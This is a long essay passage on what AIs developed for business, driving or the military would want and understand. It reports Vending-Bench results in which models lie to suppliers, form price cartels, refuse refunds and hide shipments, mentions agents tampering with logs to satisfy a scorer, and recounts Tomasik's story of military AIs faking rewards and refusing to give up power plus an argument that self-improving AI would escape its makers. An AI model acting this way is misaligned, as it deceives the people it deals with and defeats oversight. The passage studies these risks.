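The current version is harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year, during which it must pay a fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model is told that it "will be judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at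 the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. The balances below are averages for models playing alone, and the conduct described comes from both versions of the test.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
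| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Models have improved quickly. Grok 4.3, an earlier model from the same company as Grok 4.7, finished with an average of $35, less than it started with. But Andon Labs once calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in a year, and GPT-6 Astra's balance, the best of these results, is only about a quarter of that.

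Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. That supplier matched the false price.

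Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its own notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to take off sale, and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

### Price-fixing and withheld refunds

Price-fixing had appeared in earlier models. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered its competitors toward expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. When competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

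The behavior of later Claude models improved, then worsened. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels than before and no instances of the deception found in earlier models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published less than two weeks later, reports that lying to suppliers had returned. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

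Opus 5 went further in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while OpenAI's GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not reveal this for a week, while Kimi kept losing business to cheaper rivals. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total across six Arena games. It also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still moved toward similar arrangements, such as dividing the products between the competitors.

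Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to break an agreement in the July games, when it persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut them.

In September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. A model can therefore give up one kind of misconduct without giving up the others. Opus 5.5's developer may have trained it specifically against price-fixing, or price-fixing may have been easier for it to recognise as a crime than a small lie in a negotiation.

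Models could score well without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model and did not lie, and Andon Labs had earlier used GPT-5.5 as an example of a model that did well honestly. But comparisons between models can't show whether lying helps a particular model. A false quote saves money when the next supplier matches it, and a more skilful negotiator may have less need to lie.

### Why do the models behave like this?

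At least three things could produce this conduct, and only one of them would reveal anything about an AI's origins.

If a model is told to maximise its bank balance and that nothing else counts, the simplest explanation for its lying to suppliers is that it took the instruction literally. A human contestant in a business game might do the same. If this explanation is right, the greed comes from the task and would disappear with a different one. Researchers could check this by adding a sentence that requires honest dealing, or by asking the model to run the shop for the benefit of its customers.

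Models with the same instruction behaved quite differently, so the results depend on something in the models as well as on the instruction. Claudius was also told to make a profit, but it gave away a tungsten cube. The samples are small, though. The September comparison used six solo runs per model and four Arena games.

The inheritance claim is that training on business tasks could shape a model's goals. A model rewarded for making money in thousands of simulated firms might learn to pursue money in general, and would then favour revenue even when nobody had asked it to. Anthropic has raised the possibility of training models with rewards for sound business decisions, but as a longer-term prospect. The changes from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggest that training affects how a model does business. But developers change many things between models, so a difference in conduct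 could come from programming tasks, human ratings or an attempt to correct an earlier fault.

For a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model to run profitable shops and another copy on an equal number of tasks that don't involve money. Then they would give both copies a job in which profit isn't the goal, such as planning a hospital's visiting hours. If the first copy kept trying to raise revenue from paid parking and the gift shop, its business training would have given it an aim that persisted outside business. The vending tests can't show this, because they measure behaviour only while the model is under orders to make money.

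The remaining explanation is that the models suspect the shop isn't real. Refusing a refund to an imaginary customer hurts nobody, and people who would never cheat a neighbour will still try to bankrupt one at Monopoly. Newer models may also be better at noticing when a situation isn't real. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge quoted by Futurism, said that models have gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation.

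Petersson does not find this reassuring. According to TechFeed, he says nobody has established that AI models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people tell a video game from life. A model that lies whenever it believes it is in a simulation will also lie to real suppliers whenever it mistakes real business for a simulation. Days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic's own assessment found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception of the company's recent models. The two findings are compatible if the model behaves differently in an ordinary audit than in a contest for money, which it might do whether or not it recognises either as a test.

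In Project Vend, models ran shops with real suppliers and customers, and they were far too generous rather than dishonest. That does not settle the matter, because those models were older, their customers were colleagues who enjoyed teasing them, and they had no competitors. Settling it would require running the same model, with the same instructions, in a real shop and a simulated one.

### What a business AI would probably aim at

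Without the direct test, we can best infer the aims of an AI trained mainly on running firms from what its owners could measure. An owner wants the firm to do well, but training requires a number, such as profit this quarter, orders packed per hour or the balance on a certain date. As with the furniture firm, training would favour whatever raised that number.

The AI's aims would differ from its owner's wherever the score left something out. In Vending-Bench, a refund lowers the balance at once, while a customer's goodwill raises it only if it brings in more sales before the year ends. A model trained on such a score could learn that complaints are a cost to avoid. Real owners might extend the period or subtract something for each complaint. Both changes would help, but penalizing complaints would also give the AI a reason to make complaining difficult.

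Seymour Cash is a small example of how a target can be met without achieving its purpose. Its rules limited low prices, and discounts fell sharply, but refunds and store credits made up much of the difference. Cash was probably not exploiting a loophole on purpose, since it gained nothing from the refunds. Even so, anyone who looked only at discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

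Output is another possible aim, and it can conflict with profit. Manna's first purpose was a consistent standard of service, so its descendant might care more about spotless restrooms than about money. A scheduling program's descendant might keep filling shifts the firm no longer needed. A business AI would not necessarily be greedy, because most software inside a firm has a narrower target than the firm's profit, usually chosen by the department that buys it.

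### What it would understand

An AI that had learned from running firms would probably be good at predicting how people respond to incentives. The vending models already show some of this skill. To invent a believable price history, Opus 5.5 had to estimate what a supplier would believe and how far the supplier would lower its price to win a customer. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, which requires some understanding of the power a supplier has over firms that depend on it. With more practice, such a system could develop a very good understanding of contracts, budgets, hierarchies and the ways departments get around rules.

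An AI developed to run businesses would understand less about whatever the firm's records omit. In Brain's story, customers have buttons for their complaints, while employees say little to Manna, the program that manages them, except "OK". Whether Jane, one of the employees, enjoyed the work or dreaded it, Manna would receive the same data until she resigned. The narrator remembers having to turn his brain back on after a shift. Nothing in the restaurant measures this, so Manna would never learn about it from running more restaurants.

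This kind of ignorance is much less likely in a system that started as a language model. Human writing includes many accounts of people who hate their jobs, so a model trained on it can describe what a day of headset instructions would be like without ever having managed anyone. Business training would add knowledge about the firm without necessarily removing what the model had already learned about people. The danger is that the model would stop using that earlier knowledge. If its score didn't depend on whether Jane was miserable, training would give it no reason to consider this when planning her day.

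Opus 5's conduct in the cartel games looks like an example. It named the law and then proposed dividing up the products. A program descended from scheduling software would have fixed prices if it could, without knowing that a law existed.

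## What would an AI developed to drive vehicles want and understand?

Driving is a narrower job than running a firm, but it gives much quicker feedback. A shop may need months to learn that its refund policy has lost it customers. If driving software predicts that a cyclist will go straight and she turns left, the car's cameras record the mistake within a second or two. The software also has to constantly predict what people will do, though it can rarely talk to them.

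### From sensors to a chosen path

A driverless car starts by measuring its surroundings. Cameras capture colour and detail, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, uses all three, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

In the traditional design, a perception module turns these measurements into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. It might give a pedestrian a 70% chance of waiting at the kerb and a 30% chance of stepping out. A planner then generates many possible paths for the car and picks the one that scores best. A controller converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The car repeats this process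 several times a second, so it follows only the start of each path before choosing again.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line. The car can wait, or it can cross the line and pass. A planner might score each path over the next eight seconds like this:

score = metres gained − 10,000 × chance of collision − discomfort − 30 × traffic rules broken

The numbers below are invented, and the collision risks are far higher than any real car could accept.

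| | Wait behind the van | Pass, road clear | Pass, cyclist approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| Collision risk | −1 (0.01%) | −20 (0.2%) | −50 (0.5%) |
| Comfort | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Law | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Score | −3 | +6 | −24 |

The car passes if the road is clear and waits if a cyclist is coming. To choose correctly, it has to predict what the cyclist will do, so it needs to get better at predicting people to score higher.

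This formula treats breaking the law as a 30-point penalty, so the car will cross the line whenever doing so gains it more than 30 points. Designers could forbid crossing altogether, but then a broken-down van could hold the car up all day.

The score for a whole journey adds up the scores for the stretches actually driven:

total = Σ scoreₜ, from t = 0 (departure) to t = T (parking)

Nothing that happens after T, when the car has parked, adds to the driving program's score, so it gains nothing by buying a petrol station or arranging for quieter roads next week. A program scored on profit, by contrast, can nearly always use more money to raise its score, and it usually has another quarter in which to do so.

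This limit comes from the particular score used, and a taxi company might use a different one. If the company trained its cars on the fleet's total daily fares, the software would have a reason to care about the next trip, and its objective would be much more like the furniture firm's.

### From written rules to imitation

Engineers wrote much of the traditional planner by hand. Modular designs like this did well in the Pentagon's driverless-car contests of the 2000s, and an engineer can check which module failed. But new exceptions keep coming up on the road, each of which seems to need another rule, and information gets lost between modules. If the perception module outputs only a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner can't account for the fact that the pedestrian is looking at her phone.

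The alternative is to train a network on recordings of human drivers. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia used about 72 hours of driving to train a network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Good drivers seldom drift toward the edge of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. The researchers added images from cameras mounted left and right of centre, paired with the steering that would return the car to the middle of the lane.

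More data didn't remove this problem. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), trained a Waymo network on 30 million examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone wasn't enough. They had to add artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The recordings showed what competent drivers do, but contained too few accidents to teach the network what those drivers were avoiding.

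Tesla moved its city driving to a single network with version 12 of its software. According to the company's release notes, the network learned from millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's shareholder meeting, says that Tesla had 1.7 million paying users for its driver-assistance software by December 2026. Tesla also claims that version 15, released in North America in November, handles critical safety situations 25 times as well as the previous version. That figure means little unless we know which situations Tesla counted and how.

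A network that imitates drivers can also pick up their bad habits. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla's engineers had allowed this deliberately, but a network trained on ordinary driving could learn it without anyone intending it, because many human drivers do it.

### The case for an ancestor on the road

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, is the best-known advocate of this route. On 4 March 2026, he predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to build AGI, and probably the first to build it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", according to Qazinform's *Tesla to be among firms to develop AGI* (2026). "Atom-shaping" presumably refers to machines that change physical things rather than only produce text.

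Millions of Teslas continually record real driving, and Musk contends that this gives the company an advantage because the data come from the three-dimensional world (Kanchwala, 2026, *Elon Musk Claims Tesla Will Be Among First to Achieve AGI*). Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, uses the same AI infrastructure as its cars.

Driving has advantages as an origin for AGI besides the size of its fleet. When a network predicts partway through a recording whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, the rest of the recording shows whether it was right. A network can therefore learn from enormous amounts of video without human ratings, much as a language model learns from text. Drivers also have to anticipate other people's plans, for example by judging whether someone will make room for them to merge. And because a rare mistake can kill, developers have to care about reliability before they can remove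 the human driver. That habit might make driving a safer place for AGI to start than advertising.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, offers more theoretical support for a similar view. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that a teenager can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice because she already has a world model, an internal means of predicting what will happen next, including the effects of her own actions. She can predict, for example, that driving off a cliff would end badly without having to try it.

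LeCun thinks machines need such a model and won't get an adequate one from predicting text. In his design, an agent considers several possible series of actions. Its world model predicts the result of each, and another module rates how bad that result would be. The agent then chooses the series with the least bad predicted result. The world model predicts an abstract summary rather than every pixel, because the agent doesn't need to know how each leaf on a roadside tree will move.

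A car's planner already does something like this when it compares ways to get around a van, though only for traffic and a few seconds ahead. If LeCun is right, driving software has had a small version of the necessary structure for years, while chatbots have lacked it.

But his argument supports work on world models in general rather than on cars in particular. The teenager learned most of what she knows about objects and people before her first driving lesson, by falling over, throwing things and watching. Researchers have also built world models without a fleet of cars. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

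Tesla's experience with robots also weakens Musk's claim. In October 2026, Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reported that Musk had admitted Optimus has no "vast fleet" to supply training data as the cars do. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and to use the results to train the next version of the model. According to 凤凰网, the robots will start with data from humans, then practise in simulation and in the real world.

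If the software had learned a general understanding of the physical world from driving, Tesla would probably need much less of this. Driving may be especially poor preparation for using hands, because a car is supposed to avoid touching things, so its recordings contain almost nothing about how hard to grip a glass.

### Why a better driver may stay a driver

A car can only steer, speed up, slow down and operate its lights and horn. A language model can produce a contract, a proof or a computer program, and training can reward each of these. A driving network may encode a lot of information about the people on a pavement, but its training can reward only the information that changes the car's path.

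Driving only partly meets the criterion from the trading debate. Rare situations require wide knowledge, since a driver may have to interpret a police officer's gestures, a funeral procession, or a handwritten sign closing a road to everyone except residents. But the car can decide whether to go without knowing who died or why the council closed the road.

When driverless cars were still a novelty, one online commenter thought AGI was more likely to come from generalising a working driverless car than from an academic programme, since evolution seemed to have produced general intelligence by stacking narrow abilities. Another replied that engineers could keep adding modules for walking, stacking small objects or playing the guitar, but having a self-driving car would not make a conversation module any easier to write.

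The commenter's supporters reasonably answered that driving is part of a larger world. A car that understood why its passenger was travelling could serve her better, so somebody would eventually try to build one. A sceptic pointed out a simpler way to do this, which is for the car to predict its owner's destination from her habits or her phone, without understanding her finances or state of mind.

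Both sides were partly right. Companies found reasons to give cars an understanding of more than driving, but they didn't need to develop it from driving once they could get it from a language model.

Andrej Karpathy led the AI team for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system until 2022. His essay *Self-driving as a case study for AGI* (2024) uses driverless taxis as an example of how automation spreads through society, not as the technology from which AGI will grow. After years of partial automation, full automation reached a few cities first, and most people elsewhere barely noticed. It removed the driver but created work maintaining the cars and assisting them remotely.

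In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy also described a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. By this rule, getting a car from completing 90% of its trips without help to completing 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes that much again. A demonstration can therefore look finished when most of the work remains.

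Tesla's taxis fit this description. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk said that remote operators still take over when a car without a steering wheel or pedals gets stuck, according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026). Tesla is working on software to let the cars handle such problems themselves. If programming or office work follows the same pattern, an AI could do nearly all of a job for years while people are still paid to help it. This is evidence about the speed of automation, not about which software AGI will come from.

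### General models enter the car

Since 2024, several developers of self-driving systems have started from existing general-purpose models. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang and colleagues at Waymo adapted Google's Gemini, which was trained on text, images and other material, to drive from camera images. EMMA writes its planned path as a list of coordinates in text. The researchers acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

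*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo posted later, in December 2025, describes a compromise in which a fast component combines sensor data for quick reactions and a slower model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the fast component may find enough space to drive past it, while the slower model can recognise that another route would be wiser.

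General models also help to simulate the roads on which driving software practises. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, so its software can practise for a tornado or an elephant in the road. The simulator can depict an elephant, though Waymo's cars have recorded few, because Genie 3 learned what one looks like from a broad collection of videos.

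Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) combines vision, language and action in a single model. It is built on Cosmos-Reason, Nvidia's general model for reasoning about physical scenes. Before choosing a path, it writes a short explanation of which manoeuvre to make and what in the scene calls for it. Nvidia reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths.

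Such explanations are useful only if they match what the car does. A model might correctly describe a red light and drive through it. Renz, Chen and colleagues, working with the British driving company Wayve, addressed this problem in *SimLingo* (2025), which also starts from a small general vision-language model. To connect the model's words to its steering, they gave it different instructions for the same scene and trained it to produce the path that follows from each.

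In each of these cases, developers start with a general model's trained parameters, then train them further on driving data and score the results on driving. Accounting software and the Pentagon's ChatGPT are also built on general models. Advocates of driverless cars expected the opposite, that general models would grow out of driving software.

### Macrohard, an office worker built by a driving team

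The most prominent attempt to move technology the other way is Macrohard, a joint project of Musk's companies. His AI company, xAI, announced it in August 2025 as a way to simulate the work of software firms such as Microsoft, whose name it plays on. Knobloch, in *Macrohard*, recounts a Business Insider report that the project had stalled after its management changed and a data project with 600 outside workers was suspended. Most of its engineers had left xAI or changed teams, and part of the work was moving to Tesla's Autopilot group.

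On 11 March 2026, a few hours after that report appeared, Musk announced that Macrohard was now a joint project with Tesla. He also called it "Digital Optimus", the name of a Tesla agent for operating computers. He claimed that it could in principle reproduce "the function of entire companies" (Sriram, 2026, *Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project ‘Macrohard’, eyes software disruption*).

In this design, xAI's language model, Grok, works like a satnav and decides what the system should do. The Tesla agent takes in the last five seconds of screen video and of mouse and keyboard actions, then takes the next actions. Many other computer agents take a screenshot, analyse it, act, and repeat. The Tesla agent is supposed to react to continuous video, as a self-driving car must, because a car can't pause for several seconds whenever something moves.

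In May, the project was still largely a plan. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, described Macrohard in its stock-market filing as a platform for creating "a fully AI-operated software company". According to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), SpaceX acknowledged in the same filing that the project was in its "very early stages", and that it and Tesla had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. Electrek also noted that Musk tends to make grand announcements when his companies are raising money. AI Spectrum India reported early on that neither Tesla nor xAI had released technical documentation, and that Musk had said in 2024 that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI".

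In the first public demonstration, around the start of December 2026, a model called Groktimus played the computer game *Diablo IV* live, using only the screen image and ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. kv.by's *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the system relies on technology from Autopilot and Optimus. Its developers hope it will eventually prepare financial reports, update websites and run simulations.

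Accounts differ on how much Grok contributes. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes Groktimus as a combination of Tesla's vision technology with Grok, while kv.by reports that Grok's reasoning and planning will be added later. If kv.by is right, the system shown to the public can click but does not yet use Grok to reason or plan. 함 also reports that foreign media have called for technical verification.

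What Macrohard has inherited from driving varies by component:

| Component | Evidence of a link to driving | Could it carry a driving system's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Musk said it would run on AI4, the chip in Tesla's cars, alongside Nvidia hardware | No |
| Method | Tesla's head of AI credits driving technology, and the continuous use of video is consistent with this | Very little |
| Trained parameters | None made public | Yes |

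The chip can run any network that fits on it. Processing continuous video is useful for any system that has to react quickly, and it doesn't give that system a preference for staying in lane. Only trained parameters could transfer much of what the cars have learned. "Technology from Autopilot" could include them, but it could equally mean training tools, network designs or experienced engineers. Some parameters that detect movement might well be useful for following what happens on a screen, though most of what the cars have learned about lorries would not help with a spreadsheet.

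An AI doesn't need a driving background for this kind of work either. In August 2026, xAI released Grok Bot, an agent that operates a virtual computer in the cloud and stops to ask its user to enter passwords or make payments. РБК-Україна's article *Grok навчився працювати за людину* mentions no connection with cars.

Even if Macrohard succeeds, it would not be a clear example of AGI growing out of driving, because its broad knowledge would come from a language model and its job would be running a company. Training would presumably reward completing office tasks, and perhaps eventually making a profit, so its aims should look more like those of a business AI that acts very quickly.

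### What a driving AI would aim at

Nobody has built an AGI mainly from driving software, so we can only infer its likely aims from how that software is trained. Three features of the training seem relevant: each trip ends, traffic law applies throughout, and most examples come from competent human drivers. If an AGI kept the effects of this training, it would probably pursue limited tasks, treat following rules as part of doing a task well, and prefer what an ordinary careful person would do to an unfamiliar solution that scores slightly better.

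An AI whose task ends may be safer than one that always wants more profit. It has less use for extra money or power, because it will soon have nothing left to use them for. Omohundro's argument about protecting goals would still apply during the task, though, so a car that had to reach the airport by noon would have a reason to avoid being switched off before it got there.

A system trained on trips that end could also learn a goal that continues after parking, such as preventing collisions in general, which would fit its training just as well. If it controlled a whole city, it could reduce collisions by keeping everyone at home. In the van example, the points for progress prevent this because a vehicle that never moves earns nothing. A more general AI would need something equivalent for every activity in which people accept some danger, such as skiing or surgery.

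A driving AI's caution would also reflect only a limited concern for people. Its training rewards it for not hitting a cyclist, but not for noticing that she is lost or has a flat tyre. Such training could produce an AI that is very reluctant to injure people but has no particular interest in helping them.

A self-driving car doesn't choose its destination. A passenger enters an address, and the car is trained only in how to get there. An AI developed from driving software might therefore have fewer large ambitions of its own than a business AI, whose purpose is set by the score it is trained to maximize. It would also depend more on whoever chose the destination, and its driving experience wouldn't help it judge whether that destination was worth going to.

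### What it would understand

A driving AI should be very good at predicting how things will move and what people intend to do in the next few seconds. It would have seen millions of pedestrians glance over their shoulders before crossing and millions of drivers edge forward before pulling out. According to 凤凰网, Tesla says its version 15 driving model can draw the car's surroundings in real time and show the car's planned path. If so, the model represents the scene in enough detail to reconstruct it, although a convincing picture doesn't prove the model understands what the picture shows.

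A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how shallow such understanding can be. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about 6 metres. Engineers hired to investigate found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side-on impact. Pulling over is a sensible rule, but any human who knew a woman was under the car would have realised that it didn't apply.

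The software would probably understand least about things that are hard to see from the road. A strike, a divorce and a change in the law all alter where people drive, but a camera records only the traffic. The software could learn from driving data that cars queue outside a school at three o'clock, but not in August. The video doesn't show what a school is for, or that the adults in the queue are parents who would be frightened if no children came out.

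When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's taxis stopped and held up traffic. The company explained that its cars follow the correct rule, treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars did this at once that the replies came late. A person at any of those junctions could have worked out that the whole district had lost power, that the other cars were sending the same request, and that waiting was making things worse.

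Language models contain a lot of knowledge about power cuts, schools and frightened parents, which is one reason to put them in cars. A driving AI built on Gemini or Cosmos-Reason would start with much of this knowledge, and road training would teach it to use the parts that help it choose a path. We should therefore expect the narrow understanding described above from an AI that learned mostly from the road, and fewer developers are building cars that way.

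## What would an AI developed for the military want and understand?

A military AI has to deal with enemies who study it and change their tactics because of what it does. A driving program may have to deal with careless road users, but they rarely study it to find out how to make it crash.

*Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes a radar failure in a conflict of the time. The computer-controlled radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre and ignore their decoys. The other side, which had the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Engineers at home needed several days to recreate the situation, write new software and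 fly it to the radar sites.

The best argument for a military origin of AGI is probably that an enemy will look for gaps in a military program's knowledge. An army can also change almost anything, unlike a spammer trying to get past a filter, who can change only the message.

### What DARPA's programmes passed on

The 1983 plan proposed spending about $600 million over five years. It promised three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a program to help manage battles for an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

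DARPA proposed these systems partly to win funding. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to develop broad technology and let uses follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought politicians would pay only for systems they could picture. Much of the money went to research on chips, vision and speech that had no particular connection with war, and Scaruffi's argument from military funding needs to account for this.

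The pilot's assistant consisted of five expert systems, programs that follow rules drawn from human specialists. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The Air Force wanted it in aircraft within three years, but by about 1991 the project clearly would not get that far.

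The individual projects did better than the programme as a whole. By 1987, Carnegie Mellon University had a speech system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. DARPA also funded a self-driving vehicle from 1984 to 1991. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits that project with the next major advance in driving outdoors without a human.

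DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a series of prize contests. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, but five finished in 2005, when Stanford University's car won. A 2007 contest added traffic and junctions. Google then hired leading members of the winning teams for the project that became Waymo. Military money therefore helped start civilian self-driving, mainly by training the people who built it.

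Siri's military origin is even clearer. In the early 2000s, DARPA asked the research institute SRI to study a "personalized assistant that learns" for commanders, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the cost of the resulting programme at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions involved. DARPA expected business uses from the start. SRI turned the work into a separate company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010, and Siri appeared on the iPhone the next year.

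*AI origin question* gives an "improved Siri" as its first candidate for the route to AGI. That route would also have been a military one, at least in its funding and early purpose. Yet Siri doesn't resemble a military assistant. Its makers carried over methods and expertise, then built a product for people who wanted to set alarms and find restaurants. This is a small piece of evidence that military funding doesn't by itself give software military aims.

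### Tomasik's military timeline

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik imagines a military AI whose makers do try to give it military aims.

His story begins in 2013 with semi-autonomous drones. By 2024, almost every country has military drones, and some countries let drones that have been given directions operate on their own. Around 2040, impressive academic and commercial work prompts the United States, China, Russia, France and others to invest heavily. Worldwide AGI research grows to ten times its level twenty years earlier.

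By 2065, armies have robots with roughly the abilities of mammals, which learn from rewards. The cleverer ones discover how to alter their own programs and fake the reward signal. Engineers penalise any robot that changes its own code, but this leaves the robots unable to improve themselves and dependent on human programmers. The armies therefore switch to AIs that judge an action by its predicted effect on the outside world. Such an AI has no reason to fake a reward, because a fake reward wouldn't defend a border. The armies also build many AIs of similar strength and program them to destroy any that stop following orders.

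The armies cannot write instructions for every situation, so from 2070 they "socialise" their AIs. Trainers teach them political and moral norms and give them reading with the right ideological slant. War breaks out between China and the United States in 2085. At first only robots fight, but they later target people too, and America concedes after a few days. Other countries accept Chinese protection. The AIs in charge of China's forces have learned to value the country's supremacy and safety, so they refuse to give up power.

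By 2100, humans can no longer keep up with the AIs, and survive because the AIs feel a kind of "filial piety" toward them. Once China is secure, the AIs, whose upbringing has left them with militaristic values, debate their next step and decide to extend the empire across the galaxy. They make their shared goals permanent in 2125, and have no concern for the animals and robots that suffer in the expansion.

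In Tomasik's story, the war achieves the AIs' original purpose, but they keep the habits they learned in pursuing it. Unlike a driving program's task, which ends when the car parks, "protect China" is never finished, because there could always be another threat. The AIs even plan for aliens they have never met.

Tomasik criticises his own story for leaving out brain emulation, nanotechnology and commercial AI. He also suspects that it makes the AIs too human, and he distrusts how closely its account of socialising AIs resembles raising a child. But he argues that if values can pass to AIs in this way, it matters who develops the AIs, and that non-military organisations might produce ones with "more concern for the welfare of weak, animal-level creatures".

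The prediction that robots would fake their rewards has held up well. OpenAI's agents were tampering with logs to satisfy a scorer in 2026, almost forty years earlier than predicted. The patriotic upbringing looks less realistic, because it assumes that an army controls what its AI is trained on from the beginning. An army that starts with a commercial language model gets one that has already learned from the enemy's newspapers, pacifist novels and histories of its own side's crimes. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, training on 56,000 documents failed to remove an association that the model had learned from human writing. Teaching national loyalty might be easier, since plenty of human writing already praises it, but the trainers would be adding to what the model had already learned.

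### Would any AI become a military one?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that an AI could become militaristic even if it wasn't developed for the military. They consider a self-improving AI with a goal that covers at least the whole Earth. This goal will conflict with the plans of others, including the AI's owners, national governments, rival laboratories and other AIs. To achieve its goal, the AI needs a way to defeat them, which could be hacking, propaganda or missiles. This also applies to a benevolent AI, because it can't protect everyone while a dangerous rival remains free to act.

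Their argument depends on rivals being close behind. They calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within one year, the first two AIs would typically appear about eight hours apart. But they admit that most of the world's AI teams are not trying to build AGI.

They also expect military projects to have a head start. An AI that rebels must escape its makers while it is still improving itself, and each task interferes with the other. But if its makers also want power over the outside world, as armies are most likely to, the AI can work openly with their help.

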